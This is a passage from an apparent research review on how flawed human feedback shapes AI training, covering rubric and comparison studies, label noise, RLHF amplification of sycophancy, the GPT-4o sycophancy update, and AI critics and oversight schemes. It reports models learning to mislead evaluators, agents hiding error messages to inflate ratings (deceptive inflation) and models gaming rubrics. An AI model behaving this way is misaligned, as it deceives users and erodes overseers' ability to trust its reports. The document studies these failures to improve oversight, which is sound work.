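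Trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection, so part of the small gain may come from stricter standards rather than better judgment. Counting false alarms would show how much of the gain came from strictness.

Not all feedback helped reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviews. The feedback in those trials was a copy of the editor's rating of the review. Feedback on a practice item can show reviewers which errors they missed, but an overall rating doesn't.

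### Guidelines and the missing deadline

Guidelines settle questions that evaluators would otherwise answer differently, such as whether to accept a rounded figure. Evaluators who follow the same rule give the same verdict even if the rule is wrong. Reminders to use a checklist may also change little, since Cochrane found that emails asking peer reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods and results.

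Longer instructions don't always produce more agreement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, cites research in which agreement fell when labels were more finely divided or when a language model elaborated on rubrics written by people.

A rubric splits a verdict into parts, which raised agreement in *Safe RLHF* and *LongEval* but can also cause every evaluator to miss the same error. Suppose a tenant asks how to appeal an eviction order. The model's answer covers which form to file, where to file it and the fee, but omits the ten-day deadline. Suppose also that, without a rubric, 60% of evaluators notice the omission and reject the answer. If evaluators judge independently, two of them agree 52% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 73% of the time.

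The developer then gives the evaluators a rubric with three criteria: the form, the court and the fee. The answer meets all three, so every evaluator accepts it. Agreement rises from 52% to 100%, while accuracy on this answer falls from 60% to zero. Adding more evaluators won't help, because the rubric has no place to record the missing deadline. A criterion for "any other serious problem" would let them record it, although they would again disagree about when to use it.

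*RubricBench* (2026) tested how much the quality of a rubric affects accuracy. Two experienced annotators compared pairs of answers from a sample of 100 items. They were 92.0% accurate with rubrics written by people and 61.0% accurate with rubrics generated by Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. The annotators never worked without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better rubrics made them more accurate than having no rubric.

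Human-written rubrics aren't necessarily better, though. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared three kinds of rubric for research questions. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their matches, ordinary model-generated ones won 40%, and those from the researchers' own automated method won 70%. The study measured which rubrics experts preferred, so it doesn't show which ones lead to more accurate verdicts.

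### Rubric scores and comparisons by the same lawyers

*JudgmentBench* is the most direct test of whether evaluators should score outputs or compare them. It used 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase. The researchers fixed the intended order of quality in advance, so that neither method would define what counted as better. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write 50 versions of each task at each of three levels (excellent, good and intermediate), based on depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic for the work of law firm associates.

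The 51 lawyers who judged the outputs had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs placed in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
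| Average correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The first row counts tied rubric scores as half right, so guessing would give 50%. The correlations make the difference look larger because they combine many lawyers' judgments. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If these comparisons were independent and each had a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority would be right 93% of the time.

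Individual rubric criteria often failed to separate the levels. Two outputs from different levels received the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness. Such criteria give credit for mentioning an issue but may give no more for analyzing it more deeply.

*SoK* argues that the test put rubrics at a disadvantage. Rubrics are designed to record which issues an answer covers. Real answers differ in this way, but the researchers' instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. *SoK* also objects that the researchers had not validated the rubrics against graded answers. The intended order also isn't a gold label in the usual sense, since an output that Claude wrote under the "excellent" instruction could still be worse than one it wrote under the "good" instruction.

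### How much of the advantage is length?

Better outputs in *JudgmentBench* were almost always longer, so always picking the longer one would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers clearly did not do that, and their accuracy didn't rise steadily as the gap in length grew.

To estimate the effect of length, the researchers replaced the weaker output in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, then had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The excellent outputs' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

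The researchers assumed that length had added L percentage points to the excellent outputs' win rate before the change and subtracted the same amount afterward. All other differences added Q points both times:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an L of 13.3 and a Q of 7.0, so length is associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. With equal lengths, the excellent outputs would win about 57% of comparisons. The share not associated with length is about 34%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

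If the same split held for all the comparisons in the main experiment, their 66.9% would fall to about 56%, less than two points above the rubrics' 54.2%. This adjustment may be unfair to comparisons, because length could have raised the rubric scores too, and the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The lawyers may also have preferred the new long versions because they contained useful analysis that the short ones lacked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of the advantage was bias, but it provides little firm evidence that comparisons measure quality better than rubrics when length is equal.

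Comparisons are still clearly faster, with five taking about as long as two rubric scores. Even if each comparison were right only 57% of the time, a majority of five would be right 63% of the time, provided their errors were independent. But the researchers acknowledge that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they used length as a shortcut. The three comparisons for a task took about six minutes in total, enough to read roughly 1,400 words at an ordinary pace. Half of the pairs differed in length by more than 595 words, so the three outputs together were probably much longer than 1,400 words.

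The results by experience are also hard to interpret. Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years matched it in 74.3%. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, and they may have given less credit for length. A developer who selected evaluators by this score might therefore select people who prefer long answers.

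Evaluators can also use a rubric while comparing two outputs. *SoK* cites research on American law exams in which a judge who used a rubric to compare answers performed as well as one who scored each answer separately. *SoK* considers comparisons, as currently used, better suited to ranking models than to grading exams.

### Rubrics as rewards

In training, an LLM often checks which rubric criteria an output meets, and the resulting score becomes the reward. *JudgmentBench* cites two favorable results from 2025. Models trained on checklists followed instructions better than models trained on a preference-based reward model. In medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* reported better results from rubrics than from an LLM's single grade for each answer. But much of this research assumes that rubrics derived from reference answers are about as informative as expert-written ones. *JudgmentBench*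 calls that an open question in fields where experts dispute the reference answers.

A rubric can also bring an LLM's scores closer to human verdicts, though closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a reward model judged which of two sets of search results was better. It agreed with people on 68.7% of 2,000 pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Removing the criteria that penalized faults lowered agreement by 6.5 points, while giving all criteria equal weight lowered it by only 0.3.

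In *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, penalties left excellent legal work with a slightly lower total score than intermediate work when GPT-5.4 did the scoring. On average, GPT-5.4 awarded the excellent outputs more points (10.3 versus 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9). Training on those scores would not have favored the work that was meant to be best. The deductions may have been deserved, since longer outputs have more room for false or irrelevant statements.

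Expert-written rubrics vary widely in size, with averages ranging from 7.4 to 30.5 criteria across four benchmarks, according to *Rubricon* (2026). The human-written rubrics that *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used for training averaged 10.4 criteria for general requests and 18.0 for expert problems in science and mathematics. Their writers were supposed to cover everything that mattered without overlap, but the number of criteria doesn't show whether they succeeded. If an expert has an independent 90% chance of remembering each of ten essential points, only about 35% of rubrics will include all ten. That paper's method tries to fill such gaps by deriving new criteria during training from comparisons between outputs.

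Training a model on a rubric can raise its score more than it improves its answers. If one criterion rewards advice to see a doctor, the model can add the same sentence to every medical answer. Or suppose a rubric covers seven of the ten things that good answers need, and the model initially provides 60% of both the listed and the unlisted things. After training, it provides 95% of the listed things but only 50% of the unlisted ones, because it spends more of each answer on the list. Its rubric score has risen by 35 percentage points, but its true coverage has risen by only 21.5 points, from 60% to 81.5%.

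Scores on new requests won't reveal this if the rubrics for those requests have the same gaps. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* also tested its models on benchmarks with known answers, such as GPQA Diamond. These are a more independent check but cover a narrower range of work. For open-ended answers, a developer could ask a second group of experts to write new rubrics without seeing the originals. If a model gained 35 points on the original rubrics and five on the new ones, most of its gain would be specific to the criteria it had trained on.

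## What happens to a model trained on flawed judgments?

Training on flawed human judgments can raise a model's score on the measure it trains on without making it better at the task. The damage depends on whether the flaws are random errors or shared biases. Random errors make a reward model less certain but rarely change which answers it scores higher. If evaluators share a preference for the wrong kind of answer, the reward model learns to favor it, and the model being trained can end up giving that kind of answer often, even if the evaluators' preference was slight.

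### Random errors and shared preferences

Suppose evaluators press the wrong button on a random share f of comparisons. If they would prefer answer A with probability p, the labels will favor A at this rate:

share of labels for A = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

When 30% of labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference appears in the labels as 66% and a 60% preference as 54%. Both move toward 50% but stay above it, and the stronger preference still looks stronger. The developer needs about six times as many labels to measure these smaller differences with the same precision.

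Collecting more labels doesn't correct a preference that evaluators share. Suppose that when users are wrong, 55% of labels favor answers that agree with them. A sample of 100 comparisons would fail to show this preference about 18% of the time. A sample of 10,000 would almost always show it, so the reward model would learn it more reliably.

Experiments with random errors mostly fit this account. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely robust to noise, but a reward model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

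That lowest figure came from HH-RLHF, which may have contained more errors to begin with. If a quarter of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 40%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random. Randomizing labels is milder than flipping them, because some random labels are right by chance. Accuracy fell most on difficult chat questions and reasoning, while safety questions were less affected.

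Random errors seem to do more harm in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that models trained this way became much worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones as the share of flipped labels rose.

These results reveal little about bias because researchers usually simulate bad labels by flipping a fixed share of pairs at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as a standard protocol. The effect of bad labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites an attack that steers a model toward a chosen behavior by flipping a small, carefully selected set of labels. Evaluators who share a bias make errors that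 also push a model in one direction, though they don't intend to.

More labels also can't make up for labels that cover the wrong material. On safety questions, Shen and colleagues got better results from 10,000 comparisons in a safety dataset than from 140,000 in HH-RLHF.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small preference in the labels can have a large effect on a model. They start from a common form of RLHF, which rewards the model for high-scoring answers but penalizes it for moving far from the base model, the version that existed before this training. With ideal training, the probability of each answer is proportional to:

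base probability × exp(β × r)

Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures optimization pressure, or how much weight training gives to reward compared with staying close to the base model. (An earlier section used the same letter for an annotator's reliability.)

If 55% of comparisons favor agreeing with a mistaken user over correcting them, the Bradley-Terry formula gives agreeing answers a reward advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. At a β of 10, training multiplies these odds by exp(10 × 0.20), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 3.2, so the model now agrees 76% of the time.

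| β | Agreement if 55% of labels favor agreeing | Agreement if 55% of labels favor correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | under 1% |

The last column also shows why noise does less harm. If evaluators prefer corrections 75% of the time but press the wrong button on 40% of comparisons, 55% of the labels still favor correcting. Strong training on these labels still makes the model agree less often with mistaken users.

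The effect also depends on how often the base model agrees with the user. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward advantage raises agreement to 7% at a β of 10. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the base model assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

Choosing among finished answers can have a similar effect. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, the selected answer is a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If 30% of the model's answers agree with the user and N is four, the selected answer agrees 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time.

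Answers that share a trait don't all receive the same reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, in general, training makes a trait more common when the average value of exp(β × r) is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it. At a low β, this amounts to comparing average rewards. At a high β, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

Suppose a model agrees half the time and every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% have a reward of 0 and 5% are unusually charming and have a reward of 3. Corrections have a much higher average reward, and at a β of 1, agreement falls to 42%. At a β of 2, it rises to 74%, because training now strongly favors the charming answers. A developer who compared only average rewards, or tested the model only after mild training, would not expect this increase.

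### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues then tested three public reward models on questions where the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that prioritized the facts. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

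They also applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with users more often on questions where the reward had favored agreement, and less often on the others. This is what the theory predicts, although the same reward model both sorted the questions and picked the answers. They also found that an existing model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

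The 30% to 40% figure may not apply to the reward models that leading developers use. The three public models had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and Shapira and colleagues note that developers often use much larger private ones. The instructions for writing the two kinds of answer may also have made the supportive answers sound more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. At least one question, about the model's favorite color, had no factually correct answer.

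Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because evaluators may favor answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this, but it fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own messages.

### Models that became more convincing without becoming more accurate

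The calculation above starts with a known preference in the labels. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether ordinary training would make a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, small and old by current standards. One answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

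For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for that task. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

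The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
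|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rates only from items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it answered correctly can't explain why they rose. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance.

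Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests evaluators wrote. One wrong program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but had an error that was easier to find.

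Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the average increase wasn't due to a few people. They also ran a control that rewarded models only for correct outputs. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the main cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

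The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the other two because its reward came from two automatic tests. The experiment shows what happens when training rewards the shortcut that people use, rather than when it uses their actual labels. The question-answering result depends on a three-minute time limit. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The limit applied to the people in the final test, but not to the evaluators who supplied judgments for the task-specific reward.

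It is also unclear how much of the passage the question-answering model could use. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and the answer options as input, although some of the model's arguments quote the passage. A model without the passage would have had little chance to become more accurate, so arguing better would have been the easiest way to earn more reward. But the programming model had everything it needed to solve the problem, and it also gained approval without becoming more accurate.

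Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it was little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. They didn't test whether more capable evaluators, or evaluators with more time, would also accept more wrong answers after the model's RLHF training.

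### When evaluators see only part of the work

Evaluators who reason sensibly can also reward bad behavior if they don't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log of the output from its commands. The agent can run a command in a way that hides error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains no error, and the evaluator may think the agent never tried to install the program.

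Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error 0, a failure with a hidden error −2, and an untouched system 3. A trusting evaluator who sees a log with no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it left the system alone. The log is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 2.5, which is better than a visible error. A suspicious evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80%, which makes the same log worth −1, worse than a visible error.

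| Average value per installation | Agent shows errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5 | 4 |
| As judged by the trusting evaluator | 5 | 6.25 |
| As judged by the suspicious evaluator | 5 | 4.5 |

Training on the trusting evaluator's judgments teaches the agent to hide errors, because it earns more reward by making its work look better than it is. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. More labels or a closer reading of the log wouldn't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in the log.

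Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message, and the evaluator assumes that silence means the agent skipped the task. The agent can then get a higher rating by printing a long log proving it did the work, even if the user would rather not have one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent produces a worse result to keep evaluators from underestimating it.

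"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if training finds the behavior that looks best to the evaluator, and that behavior isn't actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each course of events always looks the same to the evaluator. It doesn't estimate how often either occurs in practice, and the paper's experiments used small simulated tasks with simulated evaluators.

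Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by accounting in training for what the evaluator saw and believed. The agent then learned the best behavior in three of four tests, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices could not show how much the evaluator would have disliked the hiding.

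This method requires the developer to know what evaluators believe about what they can't see. For a long coding task, those beliefs would be hard to write down and would vary between people. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the model about the hidden parts, or combining many cheap judgments of partial records with a few expensive judgments of complete ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

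On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, partly because of a shared preference in user feedback. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". One of the changes was to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. These ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong.

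The earlier calculation shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose agreement scores 0.3 points lower than corrections under the old reward, but 0.5 points higher under the ratings. When the two are added, agreement scores 0.2 points higher. If the base model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and β is 10, training on the old reward would lower agreement to 2%, while training on the combined reward would raise it to 76%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's explanation of the weakened signal doesn't give the size of the rewards. The explanation also refers to several changes, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed on their own.

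According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the update's sycophancy. The company told its testers to focus on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers still felt that the model seemed slightly "off", but users rated the update well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, and OpenAI released it.

Those A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. If users tend to reward agreement, they will do so both when their ratings train the model and when their reactions test it. The testers had less reason to favor agreement with a particular user's beliefs, and their concern, though vague, was a better warning than the A/B results.

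In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and standing instructions and to add more guardrails for honesty. It also said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a small preference in their ratings could affect a very large number of conversations.

### Corrections during training

When developers know which trait evaluators overvalue, they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with a reward advantage of 0.20, the penalty is also 0.20, and the model continues to agree with mistaken users 30% of the time. The penalty applies only when the user's claim is false, so it doesn't discourage agreement with users who are right.

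The correction keeps the trained model as close as possible to the one uncorrected training would have produced, so it should preserve most of the other benefits. But it doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before RLHF. It also requires a program that can detect false claims and answers that endorse them. If the program misses subtle endorsements, training may teach the model to make more of them. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

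Other methods look for individual labels that are probably wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of comparisons with the weakest preferences made a reward model less accurate, and that reversing their labels improved it. But a reward model trained only on the strongest preferences learned surface patterns. The paper also recommends label smoothing, which reduces the effect of a single wrong label by training the reward model to give the chosen answer a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%.

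In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed every human label that conflicted with a model's (25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries). Language models trained on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals, as measured by how often their answers beat those of an earlier version. If the judge of these comparisons tended to favor the same answers as the model used to check the labels, the improvement would look larger than it was.

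*When Human Preferences Flip* describes a method that uses features of the comparison, such as length, to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. The researchers could check these estimates because they knew the true chance that each label had been flipped, which developers who use ordinary human labels don't know.

Treating bias as noise can make it worse. If a developer knows that evaluators press the wrong button 30% of the time, they can reverse the formula at the start of this section to infer that a 66% share of labels reflects a true preference of 90%. Suppose instead that the evaluators make no such mistakes, and 55% of them really do favor agreeing with mistaken users. The same correction would estimate that preference at 62.5% and raise the reward advantage of agreement from 0.20 to 0.51. At a β of 10, the model would agree 99% of the time instead of 76%.

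Weighting judgments by reliability carries a similar risk, because giving every annotator a lower reliability doesn't remove a preference they share. The reliability formula in an earlier section multiplies the reward difference by a number that is lower for less consistent annotators. If that number is 0.5 instead of 1 for every annotator, the same 55% preference implies a reward advantage of 0.40 instead of 0.20.

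Weighting annotators by reliability works better when the more reliable ones are also less biased. Suppose two equally large groups judge the same answers. In the first group, which has a reliability of 1, 55% of labels favor correcting the user, while in the second, which has a reliability of 0.2, 55% favor agreeing. Without weights, the two groups cancel out. With weights, corrections end up about 0.15 points ahead. The developer still has to know which group deserves more weight, and can't determine that from agreement between annotators.

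Working conditions could create a bias that many annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress during labeling may change what people reward, for instance by making emotionally validating answers more appealing. If 30% of labels came from distressed people who chose the more validating answer 70% of the time, and the rest came from people who chose it 45% of the time, the more validating answer would win 52.5% of comparisons. In the earlier example, with a β of 10, that would raise the share of validating answers from a base rate of 30% to 54%.

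Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data showing that it happens. They note that public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a person labeled earlier. A data company that keeps such records could test the idea by giving the same comparisons to people at randomly chosen points in their shifts, including after hours of reviewing disturbing material.

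## Can oversight schemes tolerate these errors?

Oversight schemes try to get better judgments from people before training begins, either by giving evaluators help from AI or by asking them easier questions. Researchers hope these schemes, known as scalable oversight, will let people supervise models whose outputs they can't reliably check alone, but every scheme still needs people to judge some things correctly.

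| Scheme | What people have to do | Error it should remove | Error it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written critiques | Tell valid criticisms from invented ones | Flaws that people overlook | Flaws that people and the critic both miss |
| Debate between AI systems | Recognize the better case | Trust in a one-sided argument | A bias that judges share |
| Splitting a task into parts | Judge each part and combine the results | Overload from long work | Missing parts and repeated mistakes |
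| LLM judges calibrated on human labels | Label a sample correctly | Noise and lapses of attention | Any bias in the labels |

### Why overlapping misses matter

Suppose a person working alone misses 40% of errors, an AI critic points out 72% of all errors, and the person recognizes every valid criticism. If the two miss errors independently, about 11% of errors (0.40 × 0.28) still pass. If the critic finds every error the person would have found alone, 28% pass.

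The share of errors that both the person and the critic miss is the person's miss rate multiplied by the critic's miss rate on the errors the person misses. If their misses are independent, the critic misses 28% of those errors. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the critic misses 70% of them, even though it still catches 72% of all errors.

The overlap between the person's misses and the critic's therefore matters as much as either hit rate. With the greatest overlap, the person misses every error the critic misses, so training the person to catch 70% of errors instead of 60% would stop no more errors. The critic would have to catch 89% of errors, rather than 72%, to match what the two catch together when their misses are independent. Some overlap is likely, because subtle errors are hard for both to catch and a critic trained on human ratings may learn to overlook what people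 overlook.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early test of AI critics on realistic work, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faults in code. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug and then rated several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

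CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT did when they wrote their own critiques. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review.

The researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT itself had produced. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred critiques by people who had CriticGPT's help in 60.4%. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but the people deleted some false criticisms. Unaided people invented the fewest problems and made the fewest trivial complaints, CriticGPT did both most often, and the teams fell in between.

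A person had already caught each of the bugs that ChatGPT itself produced, so this comparison doesn't measure how well the critic finds errors that people miss. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

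The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped people notice faults. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably contained more faults. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

The critiques did not significantly help contractors on hard competition problems, where they most needed help. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair and could not run the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique couldn't match that effort.

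OpenAI later built a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximize:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

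Suppose a valid comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is then worth showing only if it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. People never see the comments below that threshold, even when those comments identify real bugs.

At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, though a change doesn't prove that the comment was right. The reviewer and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are the same underlying model, so their blind spots may overlap. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computing power, its ability to find known issues fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. The test included only issues that people had already identified, so it could not count errors that both people and the reviewer had missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start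 to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### When help makes people worse

People using an AI assistant can be less accurate than the assistant alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning an older OpenAI model, which was right 75% of the time.

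Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but had no clear benefit overall. In a second experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The reanalysis found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

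In a review cited by Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. People and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, but did better than either alone where people were better. Developers might therefore get the best results by giving people only the cases where they outperform the AI.

Google DeepMind researchers tested an oversight scheme on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's model (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). They built an AI checker that searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those verdicts that matched the most common one. When confidence was 62% or lower, people judged the sentence instead.

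| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding unsure cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI was unsure about 280 sentences. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, while the majority of people, working without help, judged 71.3% correctly. People's accuracy fell less than the AI's on these sentences, so their weaknesses were not entirely the same.

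At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 verdicts are still wrong. The published figures imply that around 125 of these are on sentences where the AI was confident. No person checked those sentences because people are sent only the cases where the AI is unsure, so the scheme can't correct confident mistakes.

The kind of help also mattered. On the unsure sentences, search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached about 85% when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an earlier paper on the same company's safety plans, had warned that people might always defer to a persuasive assistant, which would defeat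 the purpose of involving them.

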